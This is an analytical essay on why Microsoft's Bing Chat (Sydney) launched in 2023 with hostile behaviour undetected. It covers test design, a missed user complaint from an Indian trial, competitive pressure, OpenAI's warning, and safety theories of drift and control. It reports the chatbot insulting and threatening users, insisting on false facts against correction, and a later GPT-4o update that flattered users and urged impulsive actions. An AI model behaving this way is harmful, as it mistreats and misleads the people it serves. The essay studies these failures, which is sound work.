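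"Harmful content" is broad enough to include some of what Sydney wrote. Wallach said that a chatbot should not threaten violence, though it may describe violence when summarising a film, so a death threat would count as harmful. "You have not been a good user" is less clearly harmful, since it contains no violence, slur or sexual content. The test for ungrounded content might have caught the chatbot's claim that the year was 2022, but only as a factual error.

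The emphasis on other harms probably came from the tools Microsoft already had. Wallach's team had spent eight months before the Bing work developing a way to measure unfair treatment of social groups, and it expanded this method to cover conversations and other harmful content. One of her sample templates is a question about how to talk a sister out of dating someone, with blanks for the person's ethnicity or sex and for the objection. It tests whether the chatbot will go along with a prejudiced user. A chatbot could pass every test of this kind and still argue with a harmless user who was right about what the date was, as happened in the *Avatar* conversation.

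Magooda and colleagues also give a template for ordinary searches, in which a simulated user called John mentions something he has read about, such as the Champions League schedule or a 2007 Chevrolet pickup, and asks for more information. The template has no instruction for John to object if the chatbot makes a mistake, or to keep objecting if it insists it is right. Magooda and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may fail to imitate real users. Their paper appeared eight months after the launch and doesn't include the templates used for Bing Chat, so it is better evidence about the method's weaknesses than about any particular test Microsoft ran.

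Labelling a conversation, whether a person or GPT-4 does it, also requires a definition of a fault. CTech's *Bird’s eye view*, an interview from August 2023, quotes Sarah Bird, who ran the engineering side of Microsoft's responsible AI work. Asked about Sydney, she said researchers and linguists were still working out when it was acceptable for the chatbot to "behave in a humanlike way". Microsoft probably had no precise answer before the launch if it still had no settled one six months later. But it could have counted insults without settling the harder question of whether a chatbot may claim to have feelings.

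The published conversations fit this account of what Microsoft had prepared for. The accusations in the *Avatar* conversation stayed on the screen, but a filter seems to have removed Sydney's message to Kevin Roose about a deadly virus, and the threats that Seth Lazar recorded also disappeared. The messages that disappeared resemble the violent and illegal content that Microsoft had designed classifiers to catch.

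### What Microsoft learned "during the preview period"

In the safeguards document, Microsoft writes that "during the preview period" it learned that very long sessions can lead to replies that are repetitive, unhelpful or "inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone". Microsoft uses "preview period" for the waitlist stage that began on 7 February, which excludes the India test. Microsoft's account appears at first to conflict with Deepa Gupta's complaint of November 2022 and with Bloomberg's report that Microsoft had spent months tuning the chatbot to fix aggressive replies.

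The statement is about the effect of long sessions, though, and it's unclear from the accounts of Gupta's thread how long that conversation was. Engineers could have known since November that the chatbot was sometimes hostile and discovered only in February that long sessions made it worse. Or they could have missed the complaint altogether, as Mikhail Parakhin's account implies. The statement is consistent with both possibilities.

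However, the statement is an incomplete account of how Microsoft learned about the hostility. By April 2023 the press had been writing about Gupta's thread for nearly two months, and Parakhin had acknowledged that his team had missed some cases, but Microsoft still left the India test out of the document. Microsoft repeated the sentence about the preview almost word for word in an edition published the following February (Microsoft, 2024). Someone who read only these documents would reasonably conclude that nobody had noticed problems with the chatbot's tone before the launch.

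Smith gave a similar impression in March 2023. In CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, he said that the chatbot had "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of a kind of conversation "that we did not anticipate". This fairly describes Roose's conversation, which the interviewer had asked about, but not Gupta's complaint, in which the trouble reportedly began with a remark about another robot.

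If nobody on the team had seen the complaint, Microsoft failed to detect the fault. If the report of months of tuning is right, engineers had detected it, and the failure was either in the repair or in the decision to launch before the repair worked. Better templates would have helped Microsoft detect the fault, but would have done little to help it repair the fault or decide when to launch.

### How a test can miss a rare fault

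Even a well-designed test can miss something that happens rarely. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 long session in 1,000 turns hostile. If testers hold 500 independent long sessions, the chance that they see no hostility is 0.999^500, or about 61%. After the launch, 100,000 long sessions would produce about 100 hostile ones.

The table gives the chance that testing misses the fault completely, which depends on how rare the fault is and how many test sessions are long.

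| Share of long sessions that turn hostile | 50 long test sessions | 500 long test sessions | 3,000 long test sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 0.7% | almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 74% |

A team that held 500 sessions but made only 50 of them long would therefore have a 95% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1 in 1,000 long sessions. Magooda and colleagues also warn that a defect rate of 0% means only that the system passed every test in that set, and that the harm could still occur in the real world.

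The rarity of a fault explains why human testers would miss it better than why the automated procedure would. People would need months to hold three thousand long conversations, but software can run them much faster, and Microsoft built its procedure to measure harms on a large scale. The calculation also assumes that test sessions resemble real ones. If the simulated users never argue, the software won't find a fault that appears only in arguments, however many sessions it runs. Unrealistic test sessions seem a more likely explanation for Bing Chat than bad luck, because the faults that journalists found did not all depend on long sessions.

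The calculation also can't explain why Microsoft made no visible use of Gupta's report. It gives the chance of finding no hostile conversation, but by 23 November a user had found one and posted it on Microsoft's website. Testers could then have repeated Gupta's remark about Sophia, or the dispute over who ran Twitter, many times instead of waiting for the fault to turn up at random. If such an opening led to hostility 1 time in 10 (again an invented figure), the chance of seeing no hostility in 50 attempts would be only about 0.5%.

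### Can only public use reveal such faults?

Microsoft argued that laboratory testing could not have found all these problems. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, said this to Roose, and Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president in charge of consumer marketing, told Axios in February 2023, "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab". In its post about the first week, Microsoft wrote that people in more than 169 countries were trying the chatbot and that some were using it for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision". Bird later told CTech that the technology "was not fully tested until it reached the users".

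A large public tries things that a team of testers would not think of. Testers share assumptions about what a product is for, and people who expect to be testing a search engine may not spend two hours asking it about its secret desires. Microsoft also let users in gradually, and Bird said that her colleagues studied new examples every day and adjusted the system in response. The Decoder makes a broader argument, that large AI models can achieve their social benefits only if companies develop them together with society.

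Critics replied that this turns customers into test subjects. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024), which quotes Mehdi's remark, argues that companies should keep such products in the laboratory until they are fully tested and safe. Taken literally, that standard would prevent the release of almost any chatbot, because no finite set of tests can rule out a rare fault. A weaker standard is easier to defend, under which a company looks for the faults it can find in the laboratory, then releases the product to a small group and reads the group's reports.

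The India test was that kind of release, which is the main weakness in Microsoft's defence. Members of the public were using the chatbot for their own purposes, and at least one of them reported the fault that Microsoft would later describe as a lesson of the preview. Willison called the discovery of the thread a "bombshell twist" for this reason. Microsoft's own method also allowed for such reports, as Wallach named user feedback alongside red-teaming as a good way to identify harms once a system is in use. She added that if mitigations aren't enough, a company can always delay a product or decide not to release it.

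The Indian thread had already shown the insults and the refusal to accept correction, so Microsoft did not need a larger public to discover them. It plausibly did need one to discover behaviour that had no precedent in the thread, such as the declaration of love to Roose.

Microsoft responded quickly in February in large part because people it had given access, including Roose, Matt O'Brien and many Reddit users, published their conversations where executives could hardly avoid them. Gupta's complaint, by contrast, went to a support forum. Public use therefore helps a company find faults only if someone collects users' reports and passes them to the engineers.

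Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI systems, told CBS News that drug makers must run clinical trials of new drugs and show that they know the side effects, while technology companies face no such requirement for much of what they build. Like the India test, clinical trials involve people, because laboratory work can't reveal every side effect, but researchers must record what happens to the volunteers. Microsoft has not explained how it collected or read complaints from the India test.

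## Did competition lead Microsoft to discount the warnings?

The common view is that Microsoft knew its chatbot could turn hostile and launched it anyway because it was racing its competitors. In Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*, for example, the writer suspected, like many others, that Microsoft had rushed the chatbot to market to get more people using its ad-funded search engine.

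The evidence that Microsoft was in a hurry is strong. It is much harder to show that the people who decided on the launch had heard about the hostility, or that they would have acted differently with more time. People also use "the warnings" to mean at least three things. Microsoft's ethicists wrote about the dangers of chatbots in 2022, OpenAI reportedly advised Microsoft to go more slowly, and Deepa Gupta complained on a support forum that the chatbot had been insulting. Microsoft could have discounted one of these without noticing another.

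### The race after ChatGPT

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to start a race. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that early testers weren't sure what to talk to it about, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, doubted a public release would work. More than a million people tried it within five days. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Around the end of January 2023, Altman texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that OpenAI had run out of capacity and turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

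Google feared for its search business. In January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described the company's "code red" over AI products and its proposed "green lane" to assess their risks faster. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, changed the company's agenda within nine days in December 2022. He turned to its top lawyer, Kent Walker, to win over the executives who reviewed the safety of its products.

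Microsoft had less to lose in search than Google and more to gain. According to Kahn, Google had over 90% of the global search market and took in $120 billion from search in the first nine months of 2022, while Bing had about 3% of the market. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, Microsoft told investors when it relaunched Bing that each percentage point it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. At that rate, a three-month delay in gaining one point would cost about $500 million in revenue. The loss could be much larger if a rival launched first and kept the users.

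Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on Monday 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. This shows how close the race had become, but the announcement can't have caused the Bing launch, because an event for nearly 100 journalists takes more than a day to arrange. Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune that the speed of Microsoft's rollout had caught Google off guard. The blogger John Gruber (2023) thought it significant that Microsoft was opening Bing to "real people now", while Google had only announced Bard. He also quoted Nadella's comment that "A new race is starting".

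Nadella told The Verge that Google was the "800-pound gorilla" in search and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", according to Fortune (2023). He later attributed his challenge to Google to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). By October he was testifying in the antitrust case against Google about how hard it was to escape the company's power in search (Oreskovic, 2023, *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*). His remarks leave little doubt that he saw the launch as an attack on Google, but they don't show that he or anyone around him knew how the chatbot had treated users in India.

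### The pressure inside Microsoft

New York Times reporters concluded in April 2023 that ChatGPT's success had made Microsoft and Google willing to take greater risks with their own ethical guidelines. Their report drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees. The full text is available in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

The most quoted evidence is an email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, sent in March 2023, a month after the launch. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment "about things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks". The email shows how one executive was thinking by then, but it can't have influenced the decision to release Bing Chat.

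The report gives more specific evidence about Google. In March, two reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release, and their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to people familiar with the process. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had added risks to the document. The report does not describe a Microsoft manager rewriting a safety review of Bing Chat.

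In about May 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had written down their fears that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. Some staff thought a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes made things up. Five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce its guidelines on responsible AI. Three people who worked on the ethics of the chatbot said they could not find out what data OpenAI had trained its systems on. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the training data. She said six years of work on AI ethics allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

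Microsoft had been pushing for speed since before ChatGPT. According to the April 2023 Times report, Nadella decided over the summer of 2022 that OpenAI's technology was ready, and pressed every product team to adopt it. In October the company cut its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020, to about seven. The team helped product designers apply Microsoft's AI principles. In audio of a later meeting obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team that the pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed" was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined, saying "the pressures remain the same".

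Platformer places the meeting about five months before 6 March 2023, which would be early October 2022, some eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. The recording is better evidence than Schillace's email because it predates the launch and names the people applying the pressure. But Montgomery also said that the ethics work was moving into the product teams, and Microsoft told Platformer it had increased the number of people doing such work over six years. The few who stayed on the team joined the daily meetings about Bing, so the cut did not remove ethics staff from the project.

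The same team had been through a smaller version of this dispute over Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Its members warned in a 2022 memo that anyone could use the tool to copy an artist's style, and suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in a handful of test countries in October without adopting the suggestion. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. On the employees' account, Microsoft was already willing to release a product over its ethicists' objections before ChatGPT added to the pressure to move quickly.

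Some of this pressure came from rivalries that were years old. In a June 2019 email that GeekWire quotes, Scott said he had become "very, very worried" when he compared Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's. Nadella also worried about depending on OpenAI. In April 2022 he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's report of his testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He was referring to the 1980s, when IBM built the personal computer and Microsoft, its software supplier, became the more powerful company.

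### OpenAI's advice to go slowly

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch about "the perils of rushing to integrate" its technology "without training it more", and had suggested that Microsoft move more slowly. An article carried by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer security centre, quotes the Journal's wording. Roach's *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* reports that OpenAI specifically mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses.

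Of the warnings that reached Microsoft before the launch, OpenAI's is the most likely to have reached senior people, because executives at the two companies were in regular contact. It is also vague, since "bizarre" could equally describe a chatbot that insults its users or one that produces nonsense. The press summaries don't say who gave the warning or who received it. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* dates it to "earlier this year", which would mean the five weeks before the launch, but none of the other summaries gives a date.

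The accounts establish only that Microsoft received the warning and still launched in February, although several headlines said that Microsoft ignored it. Microsoft might have done some more training in response and wrongly judged that it was enough. Neither Dixit (2023), in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, nor Roach quotes a reply from Microsoft.

OpenAI was also a competitor by then, which may have affected how Microsoft received its advice. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023) reports that OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and that some Microsoft employees feared it would overshadow the new Bing. Others thought Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT. Dixit says executives were among those concerned.

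A Microsoft executive could have suspected OpenAI of wanting to slow down a rival, especially since OpenAI had released ChatGPT itself after lukewarm tests. No account says that anyone did. But OpenAI had trained the model and knew its faults. It also had good reason not to annoy Microsoft with groundless objections, because Microsoft was about to give it billions of dollars. Microsoft should have taken the warning seriously even if it doubted OpenAI's motives.

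Later testimony has added little. GeekWire's report of Nadella's testimony in May 2026 doesn't mention the Bing launch. GeekWire describes the documents from Musk's lawsuit as a partial record, selected to support his claims, and Microsoft declined to comment on them. They include texts from January 2023 in which Altman asked Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best". So Microsoft was trying to profit from ChatGPT as an investor in the same weeks its Bing team was preparing to compete with it.

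### What the chronology rules out

Gupta complained a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Microsoft was already running the trial in India. The public race that followed the release therefore can't explain why Microsoft ran the trial, or why it apparently didn't wait for the Deployment Safety Board's approval.

If OpenAI gave a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT's release, some people at Microsoft had probably heard about it by mid-November. But Microsoft had been working on a GPT-4 version of Bing since the summer, and OpenAI itself didn't foresee ChatGPT's success. The notice may have irritated people at Microsoft in November, but it could hardly have caused as much alarm as there was in January.

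The earlier pressure is a better explanation. Montgomery described an urgent push to get OpenAI's models to customers only weeks before the complaint, and a team under that pressure might well put a new model into an existing trial without waiting for a joint review. This is a guess about motive, though. No account links the push he described to India, and a team could also have skipped the review because it considered the trial routine.

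The timing makes it more plausible that the race affected the launch. ChatGPT was public for 69 of the 76 days between the complaint and the launch on 7 February. On any of those days, someone could have found the thread, searched the trial's records for similar conversations, or asked for a delay. According to Jordi Ribas, the technology was still not good enough in November, yet Microsoft launched it publicly about ten weeks later. The product may have improved enough by then, since Crampton said that linking the model to search results had made it more accurate. Microsoft may also have lowered its standard because ChatGPT had shown how many flaws the public would tolerate.

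ChatGPT most likely brought the launch forward, because Microsoft had an obvious reason to act while the public was excited. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has published a launch schedule from before ChatGPT. The Times report describes a Bing team "racing to launch" in a passage that covers October to December, so it isn't clear when the rush began. If Microsoft was already planning in October 2022 to launch in early February, ChatGPT changed very little, but if it was planning for summer 2023, the chatbot probably lost several months of testing.

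### Did the complaint reach the people who decided?

Microsoft's handling of the complaint could have four explanations, and competition plays a different part in each. The people who decided on the launch may never have heard about the complaint. They may have known about it but believed that later tuning had fixed the fault. They may have accepted the risk because the first release was a limited preview. Or the complaint may have been too minor to stand out at the time. The common reading, that competition led Microsoft to discount the warnings, fits fully only if Microsoft knowingly accepted the risk in order to launch sooner.

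The best evidence that the complaint never got through is Mikhail Parakhin's claim that his team had seen no such feedback, along with Microsoft's only known reply to Gupta, a puzzled response from support.

The ethics team's records support the same conclusion. After the launch, its remaining members, who had been attending the daily Bing meetings, documented the concerns they still had. According to the Times, they worried that users could become too dependent on the chatbot, believe its mistakes, or take it for a human because it said "I" and used emojis. Neither these concerns nor those reported from 2022 include insults or threats. If the Indian complaints had come up regularly in the meetings, the team would probably have recorded them, since its job was to identify problems with the product. This is only moderate evidence, because the reporters may have left some items out.

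Bloomberg's unattributed report of months of tuning counts against this explanation, as does Parakhin's recollection in 2026 that early users in India had complained of "gaslighting". But he might have learned of those complaints only after the launch, when journalists were asking about them.

Microsoft could answer this question with the support system's record of where, if anywhere, the representative sent Gupta's post, and with the feedback summaries the Bing team received between November and February. If the representative did not pass the complaint on, competition could have mattered only indirectly, by leaving the team too busy to search forum posts for problems.

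### Did engineers think they had fixed it?

If the complaint did reach the engineers, they had eleven weeks to work on the fault, and Microsoft was changing the chatbot throughout. A developer who saw Gupta's transcript in November might have adjusted the hidden instructions, argued with the new version a few times, got polite answers and concluded that the fault was fixed. Bloomberg's account of months of tuning would then be right, and so would Microsoft's statement that insights from the earlier tests had informed the preview. Parakhin could also have been genuinely surprised in February, because he would have thought the problem was solved.

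However, he said that there had been no such feedback. Someone who believed his team had repaired a fault would have said that instead, particularly when critics were accusing him of having overlooked it. Some engineers may have known about the complaint when he did not, but he ran the division and was unusually active in answering the public's questions about Bing.

The chatbot behaved much the same in February as it had in November, which is further evidence that Microsoft made no serious repair. Anyone who had repeated Gupta's argument a few dozen times on the new version would probably have seen that the fault was still there. If Microsoft did make a repair, it probably tested it only cursorily, and a rushed schedule would be a natural reason for that.

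Engineers usually record a known fault in a tracking system, along with the intended fix and the results of later tests. Microsoft has published no such records about Bing Chat's hostile replies. An entry from before 7 February would show that its engineers knew about the problem, and the test results would show how much reason they had to think they had fixed it.

### Did Microsoft accept the risk?

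Microsoft released its chatbot through a waitlist and didn't claim that it was finished. After the trouble began, the company said the limited release had been one of its precautions. Microsoft and OpenAI also said they had shared the technology partly to get public feedback (Fortune, 2023). One explanation is that Microsoft expected some embarrassing conversations and judged a preview a reasonable place to have them. OpenAI's warning supports this explanation, because someone at Microsoft had been told to expect bizarre replies and the launch still went ahead.

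The preview was limited mainly in its first days, though. Fortune (2023) reported on launch day that Microsoft planned to extend it to millions of users in the coming weeks. If Microsoft really regarded hostile replies as an acceptable downside of an experiment, it had good reason to keep the experiment small until it knew how often they occurred.

If executives had knowingly accepted the risk of hostile replies in long conversations, they could also have limited the number of turns from the first day, a simple precaution that Microsoft took only after the famous transcripts appeared. And they would have had a better answer ready for the press than Scott's remark about the laboratory. The most plausible version of the competition explanation is therefore a weaker one, in which Microsoft accepted that the chatbot would make mistakes, probably thought mostly of wrong facts and misuse, and did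 not consider that it might become hostile to ordinary users.

Competitive pressure makes it easier to accept a general risk of that kind, because an executive who thinks weeks matter will be less inclined to ask what else "bizarre" might include. The minutes of the launch review would show whether anyone asked, as would any written version of OpenAI's warning and Microsoft's reply. The common reading is largely correct if the minutes list hostility towards users as a risk that someone agreed to accept. If they list only false statements and harmful content, Microsoft took a risk it had not properly identified.

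### Was the signal too thin to notice?

In November, Gupta's thread was one post on a large support forum, under a name that hardly anybody recognised. Concerns about language models were mostly about disinformation and prejudice, and a rude reply could have passed for an isolated oddity. The thread looks like an obvious warning today because readers already know about *Avatar* and Kevin Roose.

A small number of public complaints can come from a rare problem or from a more common one that few users report. Suppose, with invented figures, that the trial produced 100,000 conversations, that 1 in 1,000 turned hostile, and that 1 in 50 of the people insulted complained publicly. There would be 100 hostile conversations and two complaints. There would also be two complaints if only two conversations had turned hostile and both users had posted about them. Someone reading the forum couldn't tell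 these cases apart, but Microsoft could have by searching its trial records for insults.

That search would have taken little effort, which weakens the excuse that the evidence was limited. Microsoft could have justified keeping the product on schedule while someone looked into the complaints, but it should have looked into them, especially after its experience with Tay.

The excuse is much stronger for individuals than for the company. Nobody can fairly blame the support worker for misunderstanding the post, or an engineer who never saw it for not following it up. But Microsoft chose to run the trial without telling its support staff enough to recognise a complaint about it. The trial's records would show how weak the warning signs were. If they contain hundreds of hostile conversations, the forum post was only the visible part of a large problem, and criticism of Microsoft for missing it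 depends little on hindsight.

On the published evidence, Gupta's complaint most likely never reached anyone with the authority to delay the launch, partly because it looked minor to the person who read it. Microsoft may instead have tried and failed to fix the problem, but the evidence for this is mostly one unattributed sentence in Bloomberg. Competition probably did contribute to Microsoft's decision to launch despite OpenAI's advice to slow down, since the company had a strong commercial reason not to wait. There is no good evidence that competition led anyone to set Gupta's complaint aside.

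### What would a slower launch have changed?

A delay would have helped only if Microsoft had used the time well. If nobody was collecting complaints, three more months of the trial in India might have added posts to the forum thread without changing the launch. The useful changes were to train the model more, search the existing records for hostile conversations, and limit the number of turns in a conversation, and the last two would have taken days.

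More training would have taken longer. Dixit, summarising the Journal, writes that it took Microsoft several months of extensive work after the launch before people could have long conversations with the chatbot without unexpected outbursts from it. If the work needed months, a delay of two or three weeks would have achieved little. The work might also have gone more slowly in private, because the launch gave the engineers a constant supply of real conversations to learn from.

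OpenAI released its own, better-behaved version of GPT-4 only 35 days after the Bing launch. Microsoft could probably have avoided most of the trouble in February by waiting for that version, though the Sydney character might still have caused some.

Such a delay would not necessarily have cost Microsoft its lead. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, a week after GPT-4 came out, and might have taken longer without pressure from Microsoft. Launching early also gained Microsoft less than Nadella had hoped. Microsoft reported in March that Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new since the relaunch, but by June, according to Business Standard, it was still far less successful than ChatGPT. Executives couldn't have known this in January, when ChatGPT was growing faster than any previous consumer product and five weeks seemed a long time to wait.

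## Is this a case of drift towards the limit of safe operation?

Drift is the gradual movement of an organisation's practice towards the limit of safe operation, through a series of decisions that each look reasonable to the person making them. One bad launch can't establish that this happened. Drift is still an attractive explanation for Bing Chat because it doesn't require anyone to have ignored a warning. There is good evidence of pressure on Microsoft, but none that anyone knowingly set Deepa Gupta's complaint aside.

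### Three limits on work

The idea comes mostly from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who spent decades studying industrial accidents at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures work as movement within a space that has three edges. One is the point where costs are so high that the business fails, another is the point where the workload is too high for staff to keep up, and the third is the limit of safe performance.

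Rules never settle every detail of a job, so people keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of molecules in a gas. These variations have no overall direction by themselves, but managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, so the ones that save money or effort tend to last. Practice therefore moves away from the limits on cost and workload, which people feel every day, and towards the limit of safe operation, which they rarely notice.

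Suppose, with invented figures, that a team starts 20 steps from the safety limit and changes its practice once a month. If 60% of the changes bring it one step closer and 40% take it one step further away, it will reach the limit after 100 months on average. Because about 40% of the changes make the work safer, someone who looked at only a few could easily think the team was becoming more careful.

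Safeguards can hide this movement. Designers of hazardous systems usually add several layers of defence, and a breach of one has no visible effect while the others hold. How close one department is to an accident then depends on what other departments have done. Rasmussen's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. His diagram connects the accident to choices about the ship's design, the berths, excess cargo and passengers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Different people made these choices at different times, each trying to keep costs down, and none could see the whole system. He argues that an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour can set off an accident in such a system, and that without it another variation would very likely do so later.

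According to Rasmussen, the people at work can't see the safety limit, but for some systems, such as power plants, analysts can find it before anyone crosses it. He thinks the most promising way to prevent accidents is to find the limit and show it to the people doing the work. He expects less from safety campaigns, which work only while someone keeps up the pressure, and from wider safety margins, which people tend to use up.

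Bing Chat had several layers of defence too. The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review the model, the India test could reveal faults in ordinary use, red-teaming and simulated conversations tested the product, and the preview began with a limited group. By 7 February 2023 some of these defences were weaker than they looked. Someone at Microsoft had apparently put GPT-4 into the India trial without the board's approval, Gupta's complaint had probably got no further than a support worker, and the testers were mainly measuring other kinds of harm. An engineer who relied on one defence could not easily have known about the gaps in the others.

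The pressures on Microsoft also fit drift. Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, even before ChatGPT increased the competition with Google. Workload may have mattered for the ethics and society team, which Microsoft had cut to about seven people. But nobody has documented a gradual move towards the limit. To show one, someone would need to know how carefully Microsoft had treated its earlier chatbots, and the little available evidence suggests that it had tested Sydney quietly on users in India from the start.

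It may be more accurate to say that the limit moved while Microsoft's practice stayed the same. Sydney had run in India for two years with no known public complaint like Gupta's, and the arrangements for collecting feedback may have been good enough for a dull chatbot. Once GPT-4 was answering some of the users, the same arrangements were used for a system that could keep up a long quarrel. Rasmussen allows for this, since he writes that technology now changes much faster than the way companies manage it. If so, Microsoft could not have fixed the problem by returning to its old standard, as a company that has drifted can, because that standard was no longer enough.

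### Getting used to a fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can see the same fault repeatedly and stop regarding it as dangerous. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

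NASA knew about the problem with the O-rings before Challenger's last flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers had added a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. Because the shuttle kept returning, their repeated fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the last flight, engineers warned about the low temperature, but they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

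Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a norm become ordinary practice in an organisation. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* treats the launch as a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. According to the summary by AHRQ PSNet (2005), a US government patient-safety service, she looks beyond the pressure to keep to the launch schedule and identifies two other causes. Knowledge was scattered among groups that tended towards secrecy, and people minimised or explained away test results they didn't want.

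Knowledge was scattered in much the same way at Microsoft and OpenAI. A support worker had Gupta's complaint but didn't recognise the product, and the Bing team apparently didn't know about the complaint. Some OpenAI staff knew about the missing approval when at least one of the company's directors did not. Microsoft had also kept the trial quiet, which made it harder for anyone to connect these facts.

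Normalisation of deviance fits this case less well. NASA's engineers had examined the O-ring problem and judged it acceptable over many flights, but nobody has shown that the Bing team discussed hostile replies even once before the launch. In 2026, Mikhail Parakhin recalled that early users in India had complained of "gaslighting". If his team knew of those complaints at the time and grew used to them, normalisation would fit better. In 2023, however, he said there had been no such feedback.

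False statements are a better example of drift. In November inaccuracy was still a reason to keep the technology out of search, but by February it was a known weakness of a publicly released product. Microsoft had also made the answers more accurate in the meantime, so its standard may have changed less than it seems.

Something similar could have happened after the launch, when Microsoft raised the turn limits step by step. Like a shuttle's safe return, a week without bad headlines is reassuring but provides little evidence of how much safety margin is left. But Microsoft said its engineers had been improving the system, and the higher limits may have been safe by then.

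### Control and feedback

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, an accident happens when the people and machines responsible for keeping a process within safe limits fail to do so, even if no part of the system breaks. A thermostat, for example, is a simple controller that needs a target temperature, a switch for the heating, a rule connecting the two, and a thermometer. If someone moves the thermometer into the hallway, the bedroom can overheat even though every part works.

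Managers and regulators are controllers in the same sense. They need a goal, the power to act, an accurate understanding of what they control, and feedback about its current state. Rasmussen also describes risk management as a control task and stresses the importance of feedback: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

Three groups had some control over Bing Chat or the people responsible for it, and each apparently lacked information it needed.

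| Controller | What it controlled | What it could do | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bing team | The chatbot's replies | Change the instructions, filters and turn limits, or ask for a delay | Complaints from the India test |
| The Deployment Safety Board | The release of new models | Withhold approval | Notice that Microsoft was about to try GPT-4 on the public |
| OpenAI's directors | Sam Altman | Question or dismiss him | News of the India test, until an employee mentioned it |

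The Bing team clearly had the power to act, because Microsoft capped the length of conversations within days of the famous transcripts. The safety board's power was less certain. Competitive pressure matters less in this account than in Rasmussen's. It gave people a reason not to spend time setting up a route for complaints, but a company under no such pressure could have failed to set one up through carelessness.

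Leveson's approach fits the case best of the three, partly because it requires less evidence. Like Rasmussen, she expects controls to weaken with time and pressure, but in her approach a channel that nobody set up can lead to the same accident as one that has decayed. There is no published evidence that complaints on the support forum ever reached Sydney's engineers. Parakhin's team apparently analysed some feedback, so a route may have existed and failed, or it may have left out the forum.

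### Tay and the GPT-4o update

If companies were drifting, later decisions should be less cautious than earlier ones. Three other releases, one by Microsoft and two by OpenAI, allow a rough comparison.

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in casual conversation with young Americans, and withdrew it within a day after users steered it into offensive messages. Two days after the release, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post. He wrote that the company had tested Tay with varied groups of users and that some 40 million people in China were using a similar chatbot, XiaoIce. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the kind of coordinated attack that Tay faced. Like Sydney's quiet years in India, XiaoIce's good record was reassuring but came from different conditions.

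OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 despite a vague warning. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week.

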